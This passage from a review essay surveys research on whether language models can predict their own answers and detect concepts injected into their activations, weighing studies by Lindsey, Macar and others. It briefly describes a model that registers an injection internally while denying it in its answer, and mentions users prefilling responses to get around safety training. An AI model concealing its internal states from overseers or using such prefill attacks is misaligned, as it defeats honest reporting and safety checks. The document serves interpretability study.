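A model might get a positive score without predicting itself, by answering at random, picking something implausible or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked for each of these in the 12 models and modes that gave usable probabilities. A model answering at random should do no better than chance on the questions it first got wrong. A model picking something implausible shouldn't tend to switch to its original second choice. A model adding noise should have more spread-out probabilities than before. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had raised scores that none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

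Those three models all come from OpenAI, and they were not among the best performers in the Delegate Game. Ackerman takes this as a hint that predicting one's own answer and judging one's confidence are separate skills, and that something in OpenAI's post-training favours the skill of predicting answers.

But two of the results don't fit self-prediction very well. With four options, a model that picked at random would change its answer 75% of the time, and all the models fell well short of that. They were also more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it at first. A model predicting itself should find its most certain answers the easiest to predict, and so the easiest to avoid. The pattern looks at least as much like ordinary persuasion, in which criticism changes weak opinions more easily than strong ones.

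A model could get a perfect score without a second-order representation by answering the question afresh, noticing that the experimenter has ruled that answer out, and giving its next-best answer. A perfect score also wouldn't establish privileged access, because the game has no outside predictor for comparison. A second model with similar knowledge might be just as good at avoiding the first model's answers.

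### Self-prediction without explicit training

The boldest recent claim comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*. They introduce a set of tests called Introspect-Bench and argue that models learn to introspect without explicit training. Models have to answer at once, so they can't write out a trial response first. The benchmark has four tasks:

- Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of one's own response to a prompt.
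- Predict which option one would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it.
- Work out which of five similar questions produced a given response.
- Write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the same model can solve.

The tests covered ten models from six developers. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But the other models, unlike those in Binder's experiment, had no training on the behaviour they were predicting. They also weren't nearly identical to the models they were predicting. A model asked for the third word of its response may start composing that response, and a different model would compose a different one. The advantage may therefore show only that models differ from each other.

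The ethical dilemmas are more interesting because the model has to predict a decision that depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Naphade and colleagues found that, on average, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. In a hypothetical case, it might predict that it would choose option A 70% of the time, when it would choose A 80% of the time after reasoning and 50% of the time if it had to answer immediately.

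That could be foresight, or the question could just prompt a more careful answer. The paper's analysis of a different model, Qwen3-32B, supports the second explanation. When researchers asked this model to predict its choice, it spread its attention more evenly over the dilemma in one late layer. When they copied this attention pattern into the run where the model answered immediately, this produced about 24% of the shift between the two answers. Naphade and colleagues suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model thought a little harder and may not have consulted any knowledge of itself. Asking the model what "a careful person" would choose would help to separate the two explanations.

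The claim about training rests on an experiment with one model, Qwen3-8B. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 questions to give an arbitrary label as the first or second word of its response. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a question that wasn't in the training. It became much better at naming the right label, but they had restricted its output to the 50 possible labels.

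The training therefore taught self-prediction without including any examples of it. But it also taught the model to associate each question with a label, which could make the label more likely whenever the question appears, whatever the model is asked to say about it. Naphade and colleagues describe the learning in similar terms. A simple control would be to ask Qwen to predict another model's first word. If it gave the same label, it would have learned something about the question rather than about itself in particular.

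The studies differ most in whether they trained the ability and in what they compared it with:

| Study | Models | Did researchers train the ability? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Two families | Yes | Other models trained on the same behaviour | Success on simple tasks |
| Song and colleagues | 21 open models, several families | No | Near twins | No advantage |
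| Plunkett and colleagues | One family | They trained the preferences, and only later the reports | Random weights that nobody could guess | Fairly accurate reports |
| Ackerman, Second Chance Game | Six companies | No | No outside predictor | Modest success, clearest in one company's models |
| Naphade and colleagues, main tests | Six developers | No | Other models without such training | Small advantage |
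| Naphade and colleagues, label experiment | One model | Only indirectly | The same model before training | Clear improvement |

The only study here that tested models without relevant training and compared them with nearly identical models found no self-knowledge. Each positive result involved either relevant training or a weaker comparison. That makes self-prediction look much more contingent than calibration, which Nakkiran and colleagues found in nearly every base model they tested. Models may already have the ability to predict themselves, and these tests may fail to elicit it, since Binder's models needed only some fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also create an ability, so its success doesn't show that the models already had it.

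Combining the designs would give a better answer. Researchers could tell an untrained model that a near twin's answer was wrong and ask it to choose a different one, then repeat this with the model's own earlier answers. A model with privileged access should be better at avoiding its own answers than its twin's, especially on questions where the two disagree.

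## Can language models detect changes in their own internal states?

Researchers can check a model's prediction of its own answer by comparing it with the answer the model then gives. A report about an internal state is harder to check, because usually nobody knows what state the model is in. In concept injection, the experimenter puts a known state into the network and then asks the model about it, so the experimenter can compare the report with that state.

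### How concept injection works

In Lindsey's first example, the concept is text in capital letters:

1. Give the model a prompt that contains text in all capitals, and record its activations at one layer.
2. Give it a control prompt and record the same layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference is a vector that roughly stands for "all caps".
4. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and ask whether it detects one.
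5. On injection trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.

If activations were only three numbers long, the capitals might produce (2, 5, 1) and the control prompt (2, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 4, 1), so at strength 2 the experimenter adds (0, 8, 2) to the model's activations as it reads the question.

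Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that the model may have made up details like this. Without the injection, the model replied that it detected nothing.

### Lindsey's criteria and results

For Lindsey, a report shows introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

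- It has to be accurate.
- It has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. Lindsey calls this grounding.
- That dependence has to run inside the network (internality). A model that writes three sentences about oceans and then concludes that it must be thinking about oceans has only read its own output.
- The model has to register the state as a state before reporting it (metacognitive representation). Suppose someone stimulates a network so that it is inclined to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", as is natural, and the next word comes out as "love". The answer is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model recognised nothing until the word appeared.

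The fourth criterion requires a second-order representation. Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated one, but uses the yes-or-no question to look for indirect evidence. A vector for "oceans" pushes a model towards talking about oceans, not towards saying "yes", so a correct "yes" seems to need an extra step in which something in the network represents the network's state as unusual.

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words and injected them into nine Claude models. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the models never reported one. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the group, but among the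 others, success didn't closely follow capability.

The size of the disturbance doesn't explain these results. The model detected concept vectors best at strengths of 2 and 4. It detected no random vectors until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100. This is evidence against a simple threshold on the size of an internal state.

The model did need to know about the experiment, though. When Lindsey gave no explanation and asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

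In another of Lindsey's experiments, the prompts don't mention injection. The model is asked to read a sentence and say the first word that comes to mind, but Lindsey forces its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asks whether it meant to say that, the model usually calls it an accident. If Lindsey injects "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepts the word as its own and makes up a reason for it. Injecting "bread" after the answer has no such effect.

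So the model seems to check the word against what it had computed earlier as well as against the text. Training might produce this ability because users sometimes write part of a model's response themselves to get around its safety training, and developers train models to resist this. Noticing an injected vector has no such use. The two abilities also depend most on different layers, so they probably don't share a single mechanism.

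### Noticing an anomaly without knowing what it is

Only Anthropic can inject vectors into Claude, so other researchers have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Excluding garbled answers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at the best layer and Llama detected 31.7%. Neither model claimed an injection in any control trial.

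Both models were much worse at naming the concept, which they did at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" in 74.8% of cases, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. They should have been related to the injected concept if the models had a blurred impression of it.

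Three further experiments suggest that noticing an injection and naming it are separate processes:

- When the concept word already appeared in the conversation, naming improved more than detection did, at every layer.
- When the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer, and its right ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

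Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. A correct answer comes later, because the vector is still pushing the model towards the concept as it writes. The researchers compare this to a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

One attempt to repeat the experiment failed. The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials and suggests that the ability is specific to how Anthropic trains Claude. But its injections were at layers 70 to 100, whereas Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from the same model at layer 30. In their tests at layer 80, the model named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes, so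 getting none is not very surprising.

### A signal that the answer hides

A model may register an injection and still deny it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in *Latent Introspection*. They injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation, then switched the injection off. The only remaining trace of the concept was in the stored computations from that exchange, which a transformer reuses as it processes later text. They then asked the model whether there had been an injection and recorded the probability it gave to "yes".

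The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading the model's answers would conclude that it had noticed nothing. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer directly into word probabilities, as if the network ended there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at around layer 48 and approached 100% at around layer 60, but the last two or three layers suppressed it. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their two models on trials where the model denied an injection.

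The prompt can make this signal appear in the model's answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, it rose only to 0.8%.

The other results don't support the idea that the document teaches the model how to look inward. Balanced accuracy averages how often the model is right on trials with and without an injection, so guessing scores 50%. With the document, the model scored (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70%. It scored 84% when the same document came with a false claim that researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights. It also scored 84% when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and replaced the document with meaningless filler text.

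In Llama-3.3-70B, the accurate document lowered the score from 75% to 38%. The prompt therefore seems to affect what the model reports more than what it can detect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to deny having such abilities, but didn't test this.

### Does injection just make "yes" more likely?

An injection might also produce a "yes" without any detection. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the gap between their logits determines the probability of "yes":

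P(yes) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−gap), where gap = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

Suppose the gap is −4 on the question about injected thoughts, so the model says "yes" 1.8% of the time. If an injection adds 3 to the gap, the rate rises to 27%, which looks like detection. On a question such as "Is the Earth flat?", the gap might start at −15. Adding 3 brings it to −12, and the model still almost never says "yes".

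Lindsey did inject concepts during unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But counting answers could miss a shift like this one, so measuring the gap itself is a better test. The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* measured it in 14 open models from five families. On average, injection moved the gap no further on the question about injected thoughts than on questions whose answer was obviously "no". But the models differed widely. The advantage for the question about injected thoughts ranged from +4.14 logits in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one.

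The post proposes that injection makes models less certain in general, pulling the gap towards zero whatever the question. The vector is still active after the model says "yes" and supplies the name of the concept. If so, models should say "yes" just as readily when asked about the wrong concept. The post tested this, for example by asking about "oceans" while injecting "masquerades". None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the concepts matched.

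For at least one model, the bias explains the whole effect. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that a strong injection into the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B moved the gap by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on factual questions. The two shifts were nearly identical in all 40 combinations of layer and strength.

In larger models, a general bias toward answering yes seems to explain only part of the effect. Lederman and Mahowald wrote control questions that closely resembled the real one. In one of the settings where Qwen detected injections best, it answered yes after an injection 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as if it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are worryingly high, but lower than its detection rate at the same layers.

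At many other layers, Qwen was about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald first took the layers where the two rates differed as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its internal states. They lost confidence in this interpretation when they found that lengthening the question about Qwen itself also lowered detection.

### Tests that don't need a "yes"

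A bias towards "yes" can't help a model choose from a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts, switched the injection off, and then asked the model to pick the concept's number from a shuffled list. They measured success in bits, where guessing would score zero and a perfect score would be log₂ 9, or 3.17.

In the best of 24 conditions, Qwen's internal signal scored 1.66 bits. It identified "programming" almost every time and "death" and "truth" more than 85% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". In the comments on *Introspection or entropy?*, a member of the team argues that the post's explanation can't account for this, because no vector was active when the model answered.

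That answers the concern about "yes" well, but Lederman and Mahowald point out that it shows only that a trace of the concept persists. Someone who has just overheard the word "death" may be more likely to pick it from a list without knowing why. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and also report that the model identified concepts best in a condition where it detected injections no better than chance. Identifying a concept therefore doesn't seem to require noticing the injection.

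Asking the model to locate the injection avoids both problems. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten short sentences, injected a concept into the activations for one of them, and asked which it was. At the best setting, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that this test is more specific than a yes-or-no question, because sensing some general difference isn't enough to pass it.

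Hahami and colleagues also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. It was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, they argued that models could judge an injection's strength but not its source. In the revised version, the model does well at both judging strength and finding the affected sentence.

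A comment on the blog post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes a similar test with five sentences, in which larger models did better. The commenter argues that a right answer must imply genuine access to internal states. A right answer does show that the model's response depends on its activations, since the text is the same wherever the injection is.

But Llama-3.1-8B succeeded only when the injection was in the first few of its 32 layers, and it did no better than chance beyond about layer 10. Early activations are still close to the words, so adding a vector there is a lot like slipping an odd word into the sentence. The model may have found the strange sentence the way it would find a misprint.

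### Can models tell an injection from a prompt?

Singh and colleagues object to the whole method because, in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model detected. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they use the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi", without directly altering its activations.

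In the first test, five open models had to answer yes or no when asked whether they had received an injection. Four of them often reported an injection when only the prompt had been manipulated. Gemma-3-27B did so on 48.5% of the trials with a manipulated prompt, but reported an injection on only 10.9% of the trials with a real one and on none of the untouched trials. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection in any condition.

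Saying "yes" to a prompt like that isn't clearly a mistake, since the prompt does put a thought into the model's mind in a sense. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered three options: an injection, a manipulated prompt or neither. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the experimenters did | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
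| Injected a concept | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| Nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model was almost as likely to attribute an injection to the prompt as to identify it correctly. The table is slightly more favourable to Llama, which answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, although the results varied a lot between concepts. With another wording, Llama performed close to chance, and none of the other models could reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts.

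Someone can notice a tune in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could genuinely monitor its states without knowing what caused them. They also couldn't run the test on Claude. Their result therefore doesn't show that models lack self-monitoring, but it removes the main reason for thinking that a correct "yes" requires a representation of the intervention.

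The remaining explanation is sensitivity to anomalies, which Lindsey had already suggested as a possible mechanism. When the text is ordinary and only the activations have changed, detecting the change must depend on the activations, so it is self-monitoring in the plain sense. But the same mechanism may also respond to strange text, in which case it would be part of how the model reads rather than a faculty for looking inward.

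Singh and colleagues suggest separating the intervention from cues such as the size of the activations, checking whether the rest of the network uses the signal, and testing how widely the signal generalises. If the signal represents "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing.

A recent result makes it less likely that models have a general monitor of this kind. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read it from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could name the state without error, so the information was available to it. Without such training, the model rarely or never reported the state. No method of asking about it produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of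 2.2 percentage points.

### Labels that the text gives away

Ji-An and colleagues tested this in 2025 without altering any activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences describing actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and recorded its activations. They then sorted the sentences into two groups by how far their activations lay along a chosen direction. They showed the model many sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, they took its success as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

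A model might also predict the labels from the sentences alone. One of the directions separated morally wrong actions from acceptable ones, so a model could do well by judging whether each action was wrong. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels before choosing the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label.

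Ji-An and colleagues also used directions found without any moral labels. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels for these directions from the model's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model, so the task doesn't require privileged access.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models to report which of two conflicting beliefs was stronger internally. For example, a model might have learned in training that the capital of France is Paris, then read in the prompt that it is Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" from such a prompt did at least as well as the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

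These controls leave open the possibility that models can read their own activations, since an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from examples even for a system with full access to it. But success at the task is not evidence of access when the model can infer the answer from the text. Injection experiments avoid this problem because the text contains no clue to what the experimenter added.

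### Which models show it?

Sensitivity to altered activations has appeared in at least four model families, though the strength of the evidence varies:

| Family | Best evidence | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Opus 4 and 4.1 detect and name about 20% of injections, with no false positives in 100 trials | Nobody has published a test with a manipulated prompt |
| Qwen | The 235B model detects up to 53.9%, and a 32B model registers injections that it denies | Results depend heavily on the prompt |
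| Llama | The 405B model detects up to 31.7%, and the 8B model locates an injection | The 8B model's "yes" answers are only a bias |
| Gemma | The 27B model detects 10.9%, with no false positives | It reports an injection far more often after a manipulated prompt |

Results for Qwen2.5-72B show how much the prompt matters. Singh and colleagues found no sign that the model could detect injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 55% for the same model without a document in the prompt and 79% to 94% with one, whichever document they used. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

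The four model families aren't four independent cases, since all of these models are post-trained transformers that learned from human text, and Lindsey found no net success in base models. A different architecture would provide more independent evidence. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) injected concepts into two Mamba models, which carry a running summary of the text from one word to the next. But the experimenters supplied the opening words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the models only had to name the concept. One ranked the right word first for 49 of 101 concepts and the other for 93 of 99. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show either model would have detected the injection without that help.

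The trait these models share is also not very specific. Any network that predicts text well has to track what is expected in a given context, and it could become sensitive to departures from that in many ways. These cases would look like true convergence if the models shared a mechanism for turning that sensitivity into a report, but similar success rates can't show whether they do.

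## Which stage of training produces this detection, and by what mechanism?

Lindsey found no net success in base models, so post-training seems to supply something that detection needs. To find out what, Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) ran the injection test on Gemma-3-27B and on the public versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of training. Lindsey advised the project, so it isn't a fully independent check on the original study.

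The team injected 500 concepts into the finished Gemma assistant and had another language model judge whether each reply claimed to notice an injected thought. At the best setting, Gemma detected about 38% of injections and reported none in trials without an injection. Detection varied by concept. Gemma detected "garlic" every time, but it never detected 63 of the 500 concepts, including "silk".

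The absence of false positives is a little fragile. Each prompt included a trial number from 1 to 10. Some numbers outside that range produced false positives, and "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report an injected thought about apples.

The Gemma base model said "yes" on 42.3% of untouched trials and about 40% of injected ones, so its answers did not distinguish between them. The prompt states that half of the trials contain an injection, so the base model may have been guessing how often the AI in such a transcript would say yes. Its failure to detect injections probably wasn't due to unfamiliar formatting. It saw plain speaker labels instead of the usual chat markers, but the finished assistant detected some injections in a similar plain format, again without false positives.

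### The first stage that works

Macar and colleagues score each version by its hit rate minus its false positive rate, so a model that says yes at random scores about zero.

OLMo's base model gave many false positives. Supervised fine-tuning didn't help, and the version released after that stage scored −11.5. DPO, the next stage, reduced false positives to almost zero and raised the score to +9.8.

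The negative score is odd because it means an injection made a "yes" less likely. This may be partly because the judge counted incoherent replies as a "no", and strong injections can make replies incoherent.

A comparison of released versions can't show which part of a stage mattered, since each stage uses different data as well as a different method. Macar and colleagues therefore retrained OLMo themselves, using a small set of added weights and the same 5,000 preference pairs each time. DPO minimises this loss on each pair:

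loss = −ln σ(*β* × (*a* − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*x*)

Here *a* is the log of how many times likelier the preferred answer has become since training began, *b* is the same for the rejected answer, and *β* is a setting. Suppose the preferred answer is now 7.4 times as likely (*a* = 2) and the rejected one 0.37 times as likely (*b* = −1). With *β* at 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554. If both answers had become 7.4 times as likely, the loss would still be 0.693, because for a given *β* it depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, by contrast, rewards making them likelier whatever happens to the rejected ones.

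| Training | Starting version | Hit rate minus false positive rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | After supervised fine-tuning | +14.4 |
| A different contrastive loss | After supervised fine-tuning | +14.3 |
| DPO without the comparison to the starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | +12.8 |
| DPO | Base | +8.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled at random | After supervised fine-tuning | +0.6 |
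| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | After supervised fine-tuning | −13.5 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | −15.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the rejected answers | After supervised fine-tuning | −16.2 |
| DPO with every preference reversed | After supervised fine-tuning | −21.8 |

These controls remove parts of DPO to test whether detection still appears. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers exposed the model to the same good text as DPO but produced no detection, so the text alone can't be responsible. Shuffling the preference labels kept both the text and the loss but removed the consistent preference, and detection disappeared.

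The subject of the preference pairs mattered much less. Macar and colleagues sorted them into eight domains, such as code, mathematics and safety. Leaving out any one domain still gave scores between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single domain gave scores from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual text, which did as well as all eight together. The safety score has an error margin of 2.7, so saying that any domain is enough slightly overstates the result. Still, the ability to report injected thoughts doesn't seem to come from training examples about being an AI.

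The setting *β* mattered more than the domain. A higher *β* lets a model satisfy the loss while changing less. OLMo scored +5.8 with *β* at 0.01, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. When the team applied DPO to the Gemma base model, the value that had worked best for OLMo gave −4.9, and the best result at any value was +4.6. Google's finished Gemma assistant scores +38.2. So DPO can produce a little detection in Gemma, but most of the assistant's detection must come from something else in Google's training.

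### A "no" that an injection switches off

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feedforward part, which processes each position by itself. In the Gemma assistant, the feedforward part of layer 45 mattered most for detection. Replacing its output with its average on untouched trials lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%.

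To look inside, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of the feedforward parts. A transcoder breaks the computation into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They found two groups of features that work together:

- "Gate" features push the model towards answering "no". They are most active when there is no injection. In ordinary text, the top one responds just before an emphatic refusal or denial, as in "say no" or "oh no".
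- "Evidence carriers" become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds when the concept is granite, and others respond to interjections and changes of topic.

A toy example shows why the model needs both. Suppose one carrier measures how far a number is above its normal value, and another measures how far it is below. The gate starts at 10 and drops by the amount they measure. If the number moves by 6 in either direction, the gate drops to 4, and if it moves by 12, the gate shuts off. The gate therefore responds to movement in both directions, which a single feature could not do.

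The interventions mostly fit this account. Resetting the 200 strongest gates to their normal, active levels during an injection brought back the "no" and cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed levels into runs without an injection produced false reports on up to 25.1% of trials, so the gates are a large part of the mechanism but not all of it. Detection also fell gradually as more carriers were reset, from 38.6% to 13.8% after about 441,000, and no small group of carriers was essential.

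Two results are evidence that concept vectors do more than push the model towards "yes". First, the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes" had no measurable effect on detection. Second, researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. If the vectors only pushed the model along a single line towards "yes", it should detect the injection in at most one direction, but it detected both for 23.3% of the pairs.

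*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar division in other models. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions, or at none, and asked small Qwen, Llama and Gemma assistants where it was, if anywhere. They traced the answers to attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention part. In each model, a group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two later heads helped determine which. When the researchers combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the position from the later heads' injection 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the first group's injection 3% to 5% of the time.

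Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much. Their result and that of Zou and colleagues can both be right, because locating an injection requires information to move between positions, and because Zou's team selected its 32 heads as a group. Zou's team also avoided two weaknesses of the earlier study, which relied on transcoders that only approximate the network and used a language model as judge.

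Their results also show that a "no" can be unreliable. On untouched trials, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" 70% of the time when the positions had the digits 0 to 9 in order, but only 13% of the time when the same digits were in random order.

### How far can training strengthen detection?

The Gemma assistant can detect far more injections than it normally reports. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer on every trial, whether or not there was an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. On the test concepts, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives, and the share of trials on which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose by about 55 points.

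The added vector is the same on every trial, so it can't contain information about which trials have an injection. That information must already have been in the network, and the vector changed how the network used it. Weakening the assistant's refusal behaviour also raised detection, though it left the gate pattern in place.

Training more of the network for the task improves detection further. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-32B model to notice altered activations, and it detected 95.5% of them with no false positives. In discussing this result, Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the particular task instead of revealing a general ability. The same doubt applies to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), which trains small models to identify which of ten sentences the experimenters altered.

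Testing what a trained report depends on can meet part of that objection. If a model learns to report how active a certain neuron is, and that neuron is active on text about food, the model could report accurately just by noticing the topic. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses this by replacing the neuron's value with a random number during training and requiring the model to report the replacement. The topic then no longer reveals the neuron's value, and models trained this way generalise better to unfamiliar cases. So training can produce reports that depend on an internal state, but somebody has to design the training for that purpose.

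### Did post-training build the sensitivity or reveal it?

Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training develops the gating mechanism rather than eliciting an existing one. In a conference abstract, however, they describe the ability as "largely elicited by post-training", which fits a different account in which pretraining leaves a network sensitive to disturbances and post-training adds a reliable "no" that lets the sensitivity show.

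The comparison with the Gemma base model favours the first account. The top gate responds much more weakly to injections in the base model, and no single layer matters as much as layer 45 does in the assistant. But the transcoders came from the assistant, so they may represent the base model's features poorly. The layer result also arises partly because the base model outputs "yes" equally often with and without an injection, so there is no detection for an intervention to remove.

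Tests that don't rely on a "yes" answer support the second account. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of two sentences, either by adding random noise or by setting some values to zero (dropout). The OLMo-3.1-32B base model identified the disturbed sentence almost perfectly when only "A" and "B" counted as answers. This ability appeared late in pretraining, well after the model could answer simple questions about the same kind of sentence.

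*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* found something similar with nine sentences. The OLMo 3 32B base model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when the injection was at the first layer, where it resembles an odd word, but only 37.7% of the time when it was at layer 6. Even in a network with random weights, a probe could locate the first-layer injection 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. After a tiny part of pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Some trace of a disturbance therefore comes with the transformer design, but the model takes much longer to learn to report it.

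Fornasiere and colleagues also showed models a single sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. This gave a different answer about which stage matters:

| Test on OLMo 32B models | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences did we disturb? | Well above chance | Over 95% right | Over 95% right |
| Did we disturb this sentence, yes or no? | Chance | "Yes" becomes more common as the disturbance gets stronger | "Yes" becomes rarer overall, with no loss of sensitivity |
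| Do you detect an injected thought? | Many false reports | Score of −11.5 | Score of +9.8 |

In the yes-or-no test, supervised fine-tuning was enough to connect the model's answer to the disturbance. DPO then made the model say "no" more often, both about its own activations and about whether a coin it hadn't seen had landed on heads. This counts against the idea that OLMo learns a specific habit of denying that it has internal states, and it fits the gate features, which respond to "no" in many kinds of ordinary text.

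Reluctance to say yes can't by itself explain why the injected-thought score went from negative to positive. Suppose an internal signal averages 0 on untouched trials and 1 on injected trials, with a standard deviation of 1, and the model says yes whenever the signal exceeds some threshold. A threshold of 0.25 gives 40% false positives and 77% hits, and a threshold of 2 gives 2% and 16%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, but the hit rate is always higher. The Gemma base model had about 40% false positives and 40% hits, so its answer can't have depended on a signal like this.

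The second account can still hold if the model says "yes" for two reasons: sometimes it is playing along with the experiment, and sometimes it detects an injection. Suppose it plays along on 50 of 100 untouched trials. On 100 injected trials, the disturbance might reduce this to 30, while the model detects the injection on another 10. Its score, the "yes" count on injected trials minus the count on untouched trials, would be 40 − 50, or −10. If DPO then stopped it from playing along, the score would rise to 10 − 0, or +10, with no change in detection. These invented numbers are close to OLMo's real ones, but nobody has shown that this is what happened. Researchers could check by measuring the probability of "yes" directly in the fine-tuned version and excluding trials with incoherent replies.

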